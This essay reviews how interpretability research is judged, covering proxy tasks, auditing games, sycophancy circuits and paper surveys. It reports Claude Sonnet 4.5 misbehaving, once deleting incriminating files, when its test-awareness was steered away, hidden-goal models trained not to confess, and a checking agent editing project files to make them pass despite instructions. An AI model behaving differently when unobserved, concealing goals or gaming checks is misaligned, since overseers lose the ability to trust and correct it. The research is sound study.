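Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. With some of them, it also began to misbehave. The highest rates were 8 to 9 percent of the scenarios, but most directions produced rates between 1 and 5 percent or no misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved.

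The misbehaviour rate of about 8 percent under steering is the highest of 14 results, so it is likely to overstate the typical effect, though people often retell it as the model's true rate. The effect of steering also depends on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, and in a test about financial crime it stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the original 100 scenarios without steering, and in over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved.

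There are other possible explanations. The directions might include something about ethics as well as tests, so that subtracting them weakens both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave. In an earlier version of the model without steering, four of the features only weakly predicted when it would misbehave.

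This work still strongly supports judging research by its usefulness. It studied a diffuse behaviour in one of the best models of its time, and its finding affected how much confidence people should have in a safety test. The researchers did not need to identify a circuit, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet understand the mechanism. But the work met a reasonable standard of evidence for its claim, because the random directions ruled out the possibility that any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave.

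But the unknown mechanism matters for what developers do next. If awareness of tests restrains the model, they should worry about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, but they have less reason to worry if steering simply damages its judgement. Anthropic suggested that tracing circuits might help explain the effect, so even a very practical project can eventually benefit from stricter methods.

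The example is also more favourable to autoencoders than Nanda's account suggests. Nanda told the audience that the ambitious research had been useless here, and that subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts had worked instead. In a further set of longer, automated tests, however, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. Both methods worked, although the simple one did as well as the elaborate one, which is a good reason to try it first.

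The underlying problem remains. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors had.

### Auditing games

Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it never suspected it was being tested, so researchers can't check the steering result against a right answer. They do have a right answer in an auditing game, where one group trains a hidden goal into a model and other teams who don't know the goal try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with teams that used different techniques, so the techniques could also be compared. Barez and colleagues describe the game as a proxy task for finding a goal that a future model has developed by itself.

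The design solves a recurring problem with diffuse behaviours such as sycophancy, which have no single right answer to check findings against. Here the question is whether the model has been trained to flatter its users, and the people who trained it know the answer. A team can score well without listing the components involved or passing a test of completeness.

Auditors can also win the game through shortcuts. Marks and colleagues gave them training data in which a small fraction of documents plainly described the hidden goal. Some successful methods therefore amounted to an elaborate search through documents, and ordinary semantic search was a good baseline. A model that had developed a bad goal by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

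*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with many more models. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users and secret loyalty to a country, and trained each into models in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time to see whether its success rate rose.

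| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. None of the three best tools looks inside the network. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and only lightly trained against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on either kind.

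The agent reliably found flattery by chatting with the model, because a flattering model flatters people in ordinary conversation. Someone who wanted to know only whether a model flatters people would have little reason to study its internals. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent found it in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting, and in 41 of 64 when it could read conversations from another automated auditing tool.

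These results make it difficult to treat auditing games as tests of mechanistic understanding. The DeepMind team cites the original game as a task about understanding what goes on inside a model. But an auditor who wins by prompting learns only what the model tends to do, which may be all a developer needs, and nothing about how the network does it. The game is a good measure of whether people can find a hidden goal, but it can't replace a test of whether a proposed mechanism is correct.

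The benchmark may also underrate some tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate, because the agent didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more capable agent might rank the tools differently. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained with documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained with conversations and with the stronger method against confessing. Testing it only on the models trained with documents would have made it seem far more powerful than it was.

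### When to introduce the task

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, agrees with much of the DeepMind approach but uses objective tasks differently. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and any other method until it understands what is happening. It then often turns the finding into a practical task as a final check. Lindsey does not find such tasks very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

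The difference matters because researchers who need a proxy task only at the end of a project can start studying a behaviour before anyone knows how to score it, and work out what to score along the way. Researchers who must choose the task on the first day will tend to avoid such behaviours. Even when the test comes at the end, though, researchers may still avoid topics where they doubt they could pass it.

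The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this kind of exploration but doubts that many others have the same advantages. It recommends earlier and more frequent checks for most people, especially those new to research. This view is plausible, but the only evidence is a few teams' experience, and nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

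The most common objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss every lie from a model that doesn't write such statements. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their results on the proxy could improve without progress on the goal, and to test their methods on different kinds of data.

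This advice is sensible, but it gives researchers no way to tell when a proxy has failed. The goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so they can't compare success on the proxy with success on the goal. At best, they can vary the proxy, as Smith and colleagues did with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and check whether the method still succeeds.

Joshi and colleagues think causal analysis can help here by specifying the conditions under which success on a proxy should carry over. They compare methods for studying a network to ways of examining two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a benchmark in which every model that lies also admits it cannot distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of admissions. Researchers also need examples in which a model lies without admitting it, and they have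 to think about the mechanism to know they need them.

This is a good argument for keeping some of the stricter tests, but it doesn't show that proxy tasks are worse than the alternatives, because faithfulness scores are proxies too. Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit can score well on average and still fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. Goodhart's law applies as much to raising a faithfulness score as to winning an auditing game, and the auditing game is at least closer to something a developer wants.

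Barez and colleagues raise a related problem that they call proxy fidelity, where the proxies are models rather than tasks. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and the stand-in can produce the same outputs by different internal steps. If researchers search the stand-in for a mechanism of deception and find none, the original network may still contain one. The stand-in could have proved useful on a dozen practical tasks without making it any safer to conclude that the network has no such mechanism, because those tasks reward finding things rather than ruling them out.

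Usefulness therefore works least well as a standard for claims that a model lacks some behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety measures soon, and the ambitious one, which Gao defends, to people who want a long-term guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They judge that pragmatic methods scale better, but that complete understanding would be harder for a deceptive model to defeat. They add that nobody yet completely understands a large model, so the guarantee is not yet available, although the pragmatic methods have known gaps.

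### Whether short deadlines leave room for basic science

A commenter on the DeepMind announcement argued that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. A two-week check is far more demanding than a ten-year one. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that people who believe such steps can reduce the risk should normally prefer them.

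The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it. But it argues that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many interpretability researchers, because many of them enjoy it most. It also describes the two-week mark as a time to make a conscious decision. A researcher may then try another approach to the same hard problem, and fields with slower experiments can allow more time.

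If the team had regularly asked in early 2024 what its autoencoders could do, as such a rule would require, it might have discovered their weaknesses months sooner. But if everyone in the field had followed the two-week rule, they would probably have missed that an incorrect explanation can pass the usual intervention tests, which is useful to know for anyone who relies on them. That finding eventually came from research on networks that combine rearrangements of objects. The research occupied several groups between 2023 and 2024, and few of its intermediate results would have passed as progress toward safer AI.

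In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh predicts that practical measures will crowd out understanding even if nobody intends it. Interpretability work can be judged by what we learn about a model or by how much it improves some practical number. The number is easier to see, so improving it gradually becomes the only recognised form of progress. Researchers who look inside models also do extra work that their competitors avoid, and still have to beat them on the same task. Over time, the surviving projects are those that won such comparisons, whether or not they explained anything.

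yogesh offers one example, a tool that Anthropic published in May 2026 for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool might describe things the activation doesn't contain. In yogesh's view, it may therefore fail as an explanation and as a safety monitor. One tool with acknowledged limits can't show that the whole field is moving this way, and the DeepMind team does allow a proxy task to be a prediction that tests someone's understanding. Still, the AuditBench results show how the pressure could arise. A laboratory that funded only the tools at the top of that table would stop funding the ones that look inside.

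Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether future models learn to hide their goals from anyone who talks to them. If they do, developers will need methods for reading model internals, which may take years to improve. Developers would lose little if prompting continues to expose bad goals. Results on current models can't settle this because the models that would make the investment worthwhile don't exist yet.

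### A different streetlight

Judging research by its usefulness also leaves some of the bias toward easily checkable work in place. The DeepMind team openly selects for checkability when it chooses projects. It keeps only those that it can study empirically on current models, and it prefers problems with an objective task. Such tasks need labelled prompts, planted goals or some other way to know the right answer.

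Judging research by its usefulness favours different problems than strict verification does. Researchers who need a faithful circuit have reason to choose a behaviour with few components, while those who need a practical result can study one that involves thousands, provided they can score the outcome. This removes one obstacle to studying diffuse behaviours, the demand for a tidy mechanism, but not the other, which is that some behaviours are hard to score at all.

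The team gives an example of a problem that it still finds difficult to study productively. Future models may reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, which would make their reasoning much harder to read. The team thinks detecting deception in such reasoning is extremely important, but it is so unsure what these models will look like that it recommends working on problems where researchers can get feedback now.

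## Why behaviours spread across a network are harder to verify

Strict standards push researchers away from behaviours spread across a network only if those behaviours take disproportionately more work to verify. There are good reasons to expect that they do, but how much more depends heavily on the specific claim and on how researchers score the behaviour.

### Small effects and many prompts

In a hypothetical model, the right answer scores 4.0 higher than the wrong one on average, a gap called the logit difference. Researchers ablate the model's components one at a time and estimate each contribution with a standard error of 0.05, which is roughly the error to expect from testing only some of the possible prompts. The example assumes that effects are additive, so the separate contributions sum to 4.0.

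If 20 components contribute 0.2 each, every effect is four standard errors from zero, and chance would rarely produce one that large. If 2,000 components contribute 0.002 each, every effect is only 0.04 standard errors from zero, too small to distinguish from no effect. Raising that to four standard errors would require a standard error 100 times smaller. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, this takes 10,000 times as many prompts for each component, and there are also 100 times as many components to test.

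| | 20 components | 2,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Contribution in standard errors | 4 | 0.04 |
| Standard error needed for equal certainty | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Prompts per component | N | 10,000 × N |
| Prompts for all components | 20 × N | 20 million × N |

The millionfold increase applies only if researchers want a result for each component. If they ablate 100 of the 2,000 components together, the effect is 0.2 again and the original number of prompts is enough. This shows that the group matters, but not which of its members do. The hard part is knowing which components to group, because a group made up mostly of irrelevant ones would have a much smaller effect.

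The example also assumes that small effects are as noisy as large ones, but whether they are depends on the score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one input at a time. The effect often varied between inputs by about half its average size. If noise shrinks in proportion to the effect like this, a contribution of 0.002 takes no more prompts to detect than one of 0.2. In principle, four prompts would put either of them four standard errors from zero.

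Scores for open-ended replies don't have this advantage. Suppose a judge marks each reply as flattering or not, and about half of them are. Because each mark is a yes or a no, the noise stays the same however little a component contributes. To detect a change of 10 percentage points at four standard errors, researchers need about 800 replies with the component and 800 without it. For a change of 1 point, they need about 80,000 of each. Researchers therefore need the most replies for behaviours that are diffuse in both senses, with many small contributors and no precise score.

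### Components that compensate for each other

In real networks, the combined effect of several components often isn't the sum of their individual effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads in a large language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. Measuring how much a component directly pushes the output toward an answer then gives a different estimate of its importance than measuring how much the output changes without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this self-repair also happens on ordinary text and after the loss of a single head. The repair was imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying their ablation results by a constant.

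The name task shows how large the error can be. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small together with their eight backups, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Testing the heads one at a time and adding up the results would have missed nearly half of the damage.

Testing components in combination could address this, but 2,000 components make about two million pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Gong and colleagues instead measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. The number of tests then rises only in proportion to the number of candidates. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that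 used only the intact network. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit cut a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

The shortcut works only if researchers already know which main components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups. For a behaviour with thousands of small contributors, there may be no small main group to start from.

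Self-repair may also be more regular than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. Instead of just deleting the signal in these neurons, the researchers varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is the one for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of most other components followed a straight line:

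contribution = *a* + γλ

Here *a* is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal model the component contributes −1.0, so it works against the right answer. Ablating the signal changes its contribution to 0.5, which looks like a backup switching on, even though the component's response to the signal hasn't changed.

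Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a response clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. The lines also predicted the contributions at signal strengths not used to fit them, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. On the name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

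If the rule holds widely, researchers could measure a few signal strengths and predict how the rest of the network will compensate, which would make redundancy much less of an obstacle. So far Ahmad and colleagues have tested it on two well-defined tasks, and in both they could start from a few components that produced much of the behaviour.

### Matched inputs

That experiment needed pairs of statements that differed only in the fact that made one true and the other false. Activation patching needs similar pairs, and for the name task, a program can make thousands of them by changing a name. For flattery, a researcher might change "I wrote this poem" to "a stranger wrote this poem". But this also changes whose feelings are at stake and what kind of advice would help, and an honest reply might differ for those reasons alone. The two replies may also diverge from the first word, so there is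 no single place to compare scores.

The choice of input pair matters even on clearly defined tasks. When Méloux and colleagues created the second input by adding random noise to the first, the circuit they found in GPT-2 small depended on how much noise they added.

Some researchers have avoided this difficulty by studying a clearly defined form of sycophancy, in which a model knows the right answer to a question but gives a wrong one that the user prefers. The matched input is the same question without the pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), patching the outputs of ten attention heads in Mistral-7B from the plain version of a prompt into the misleading one cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 to 18.6 percent. Patching more heads made little further difference.

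*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched heads one at a time, as in the name-mover study, on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Heads that mattered for sycophancy tended to matter for lying too. The method became impractical on the team's hardware at 32 billion parameters, but model size would cause the same problem on a clearly defined task. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find heads associated with sycophancy in Google's Gemma-3. One of these heads attended almost entirely to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees. Steering heads found this way made the model give in less often.

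These results are strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy is always too diffuse for strict methods. At least in this form, a few heads produce much of the behaviour, and researchers can test them with the same interventions they use on the name task. But each study first made the behaviour clearly defined by choosing questions with right answers.

### No agreed score for sycophancy

Other kinds of sycophancy may work differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three benchmarks because people define the behaviour so differently. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another counts how often it repeats the user's opinions on politics and philosophy, and the third measures how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. According to *PARROT* (2025), the earlier benchmark Syco-bench also has separate tests for different kinds of sycophancy,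 such as taking the user's side and accepting the user's delusions. The correlations between models' scores on these tests are below 0.3, so a model that does badly on one may do well on another.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion. It also notes that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has compared with human judgement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that most studies of sycophancy don't ask people anything, even though sycophancy means seeking people's approval.

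*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tries to measure sycophancy where there is no right answer. It starts from an earlier list that divides sycophancy into five parts: validating feelings, endorsing the user's side in a moral conflict, hedging, avoiding recommendations, and accepting the user's assumptions. Nobody knew how much each part contributed to people's sense that a model is sycophantic, or whether the list was complete.

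A circuit that makes a model give in to users on factual questions could pass every test, and readers still couldn't tell whether it plays any part in the model's praise for bad poems. Researchers would at least have to say which kind of sycophancy they studied.

### Whether crisp circuits pass

If crisp circuits easily passed demanding tests, these difficulties would give them a large advantage. Several recent studies suggest that they often don't pass.

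A sound circuit should look much the same when researchers repeat the search on slightly different data. Méloux and colleagues tested this on the name task, the year comparison and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They repeatedly resampled the original examples, leaving some out and duplicating others, and ran the search again on each new dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.56, well below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

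Part of the instability came from the fast approximations used to search large networks. With one common approximation, a connection's estimated effect often varied between inputs by more than its average size. This relative variation was about twice that of the exact measurement. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

Analysts' choices also matter. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work, and circuits could be part of that evidence. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would submit the same account of the name task in GPT-2 small. He fixed his analysis plan in advance and varied seven choices, such as how to ablate components and which score to use, taking every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met his threshold. He then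 used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether most of it lay in the early, middle or late layers.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common was that it is in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent.

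Both numbers overstate the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and two circuits of such different sizes can't overlap much even if the larger one contains the smaller. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, their locations differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. So the searches did find something, but an analyst who relied on one of them would have a fair chance of naming the wrong part of the network. The circuits also did not seem to be versions of one mechanism, because knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right. The study covers one model and one task.

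The faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automated search methods. They used four tasks in ordinary language models, including the name task. They counted a circuit as better if it matched more of the full model's answers on new prompts or, for the year comparison, if it gave more correct answers. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the search method. That circuit was usually only slightly worse, by about one or two percentage points on average.

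It could be much larger when they replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros instead of activations from other prompts. On one small network built around a known circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72 percent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points. Geng and colleagues think this happens because the replacements give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. When they restored some of the real signals, the ranking reversed in favour of the better circuit in 96 of 100 selected cases. This problem may well be worse for diffuse behaviours, since any small circuit leaves out more of the components that its members normally depend on.

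Even a perfect score may not settle which explanation is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

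When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, so networks that do many things may have fewer competing explanations than these toy models. Requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out should also eliminate some candidates. But they don't expect simplicity to narrow the candidates to one, and they ask why anyone should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than another.

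A component can pass several tests of its supposed role and still fail another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. In Qwen, one head seemed to represent which operation to perform. Ablating it hurt performance, information about the task could be read from its activation, and restoring that activation repaired 82 percent of the damage. If the head does represent the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

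The move raised the score of the addition answer by 1.21. But an activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying general context and not a specific instruction to add. No head tested this way passed. This is limited evidence, because Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and had no proof that the test would detect such an instruction in a real model's attention heads.

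These studies weaken the view that strict standards cleanly separate easy behaviours from hard ones. Crisp circuits look well verified partly because few reviewers ask whether they are stable or unique. If reviewers began to require an overlap of 0.8, many studies of the name task might fail, and crisp tasks would lose some of their appeal. But none of these studies tested a diffuse behaviour, so they can't show that crisp and diffuse circuits fail equally often, and diffuse ones could easily do worse. Repeating the resampling test on the name task and on sycophancy in the same model would provide a useful comparison.

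### Whether there is a simple mechanism to find

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks better tests won't solve the problem, because most behaviours have no simple mechanism. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare large AI models to the weather, another complex system in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model by tracing its neurons.

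The main argument of an essay in AI Frontiers is that any explanation of an advanced model short enough to keep in mind has to leave things out. The model's parameters fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what it does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The explanation will omit the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often the cases where safety problems arise. As an example, the essay cites a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the components involved in one task took months, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

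They would rather study representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

The compression argument is convincing for a whole model but much less so for a single behaviour. A model too complicated to summarise can still use ten heads for most of its decisions to give in to a user. The true-or-false experiments fit both sides of the argument, because just one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict but the remainder had no such simple source. The name-mover circuit's failure to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes also supports the warning about unusual cases.

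*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to this kind of scepticism in general. It accepts that current methods may never produce the explanations people need, but treats this as a reason to look for better ones. It also acknowledges a case that supports the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit at any stage.

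If Hendrycks is right about diffuse behaviours, no list of components can explain them, and researchers who must provide one will sensibly study something else. That would be a reason to change what they have to prove, but not to accept weaker proof. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, yet they check their forecasts against the weather every day. Researchers can test claims about representations in a similar way, for example by using random directions as a control, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These claims may also take less work to test, just as ablating 100 components together takes less work than ablating them one at a time.

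### Whether automation makes checking cheaper

AI agents can now do some of the checking. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results and tests whether they extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects. An AI research agent had produced 20 of these, ten that replicated known results and ten that addressed open questions. The other ten were code that human researchers had published with their papers.

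The checking agent and human experts used the same checklists and agreed on more than 80 percent of the items. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. It usually finished in under half an hour on the AI-produced projects and in about an hour on the human ones, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average. Agreement dropped to about 45 percent when the agent did not run the code. In one replication of the name-mover study, the research agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2 percent of the full model's performance.

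The checking agent needs supervision too. In early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, despite instructions not to. It also missed 20 problems that human experts caught, including an effect reported as an average but taken from a single task. Those experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one human reviewer.

Agents can make checking less work for people, but this may not change which topics attract researchers. If agents speed up all checks equally, clear-cut mechanisms will still be easier to verify than behaviours spread across a network. Agents can also write the prompts needed to detect a small effect, but they can't reduce the number required.

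Work on diffuse behaviours could still gain more from automation, because agents can do more of it, such as writing matched prompts and reading thousands of replies. Bai and colleagues included open questions such as finding circuits for sarcasm and uncertainty, so their procedure doesn't depend on a clearly defined task. But their checklist covers whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a study with a poor measure of sarcasm could still pass. People would still have to compare an agent's judgements of sarcasm or flattery with their own.

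## What interpretability papers study, and the possible causes

If researchers avoid behaviours that are hard to verify, their papers should cluster on small models and well-defined tasks. Several groups have counted interpretability papers in recent years, and their results confirm part of this prediction. But their samples differ greatly, and most of the counts sort papers by method rather than by model size or kind of behaviour.

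### What the counts show

ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that the two conferences published 90 papers on the subject in 2020 and 160 in 2023. No other track that ran throughout the period grew as fast. To see who used this work, they collected all the papers the conferences published between 2018 and 2023, along with all the papers that cited them or were cited by them, 185,384 in total.

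This is the largest of the counts, but we can learn little from it about toy tasks. Mosbach and colleagues included any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally, so a study of a chatbot's mistakes counts the same as a study of a circuit. They also left out ICLR and the other big machine-learning conferences, LessWrong, and the blogs of AI companies, where much of the mechanistic work appears.

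In a survey that accompanied the count, NLP researchers said what they thought interpretability lacked. Mosbach and colleagues observed that the most influential papers often had those qualities. Their example of a paper that moved beyond toy models was the name-mover study, which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small. Expectations have changed considerably since 2024, when people could still cite that circuit as a step toward realism.

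In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) counted the methods used in interpretability papers. They retrieved 14,676 papers and had a Google language model discard the irrelevant ones based on their titles and abstracts, which left 2,009. The same model labelled the properties of each remaining paper's method. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that more than 90 percent of the labels for each property were correct.

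Mechanistic work made up only about 12 percent of interpretability papers in NLP. The largest group estimated how much each part of an input affected the answer, though its share fell from about 45 percent in 2017 to 30 percent in 2024. The share of papers in which a model explains its own answer in words rose from about 10 to 25 percent. Researchers can apply both approaches to any text a model can handle, including medical records, so neither needs a toy task. The habit of working on toy tasks is therefore specific to mechanistic research rather than common to interpretability as a whole.

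Even some mechanistic researchers moved to large models. Within NLP, the share of interpretability papers that used a large language model rose from 2.5 percent in 2022 to 66.7 percent in 2024. In 2023 and 2024, mechanistic studies made up 15.2 percent of the papers that used one and 10.6 percent of those that did not, so mechanistic researchers seem to have adopted large models at least as readily as other interpretability researchers. However, the labels don't record how large each model was, or whether researchers studied it or used it as a tool.

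A more recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much mechanistic work concerns safety. It lists 233 studies by topic, method and place of publication. It doesn't report totals, but a count of the rows gives 35 studies on safety and reliability and 12 that mainly searched for a circuit. Only one study is in both groups. Of the 35 safety studies, 20 used steering.

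Safety is a common topic in this sample, but people who study it rarely look for circuits. This could be because circuits for safety-relevant behaviours are too hard to verify, or because people who want to change a behaviour have little use for a circuit when steering works. This sample isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and it probably understates how many circuit studies exist, since the survey was designed to find work with practical applications.

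The best available evidence on circuits is a qualitative judgement. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that most detailed circuit analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. They recorded the size of the models in each study they reviewed but published no tally. A tally would be easy to produce and more useful than any of the larger counts, because the argument about narrowing is mostly about circuits.

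### The tasks that stay in use

Researchers have also used the name task to study models other than the one it came from. Sawant and Krejčí describe a study that used it to check whether existing tools work on Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The tools worked, and they showed that Mamba solves the task differently, by shifting each name one position forward. Another study reduced the task to symbols and found that a network with one layer and two attention heads could solve it perfectly.

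The benchmark with the most influence on circuit research also includes it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on the name task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They tested four ordinary language models, with these results:

| Model | Name task | Questions about colours | Addition | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
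| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The colour questions are very easy. A typical prompt states that a box is brown, then asks what colour the box is and gives four options. GPT-2 small almost always fails. Researchers can't study how a model does a task it can't do, so those who have settled on GPT-2 small have few tasks to choose from. The name task is one of them. Mueller and colleagues think it became popular because even small models do it well. If so, researchers may have chosen the model first, then picked the name task because it was one of the few the model could do.

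The benchmark's scoring also limits which tasks can join it. For each prompt, there is an altered prompt with a different set of names, numbers or options. Let *m* be the average gap between the scores of two answers, one that is right for the original prompt and one that is right for the altered prompt. If *N* is the full network, *C* is a circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated, the faithfulness of the circuit is

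*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

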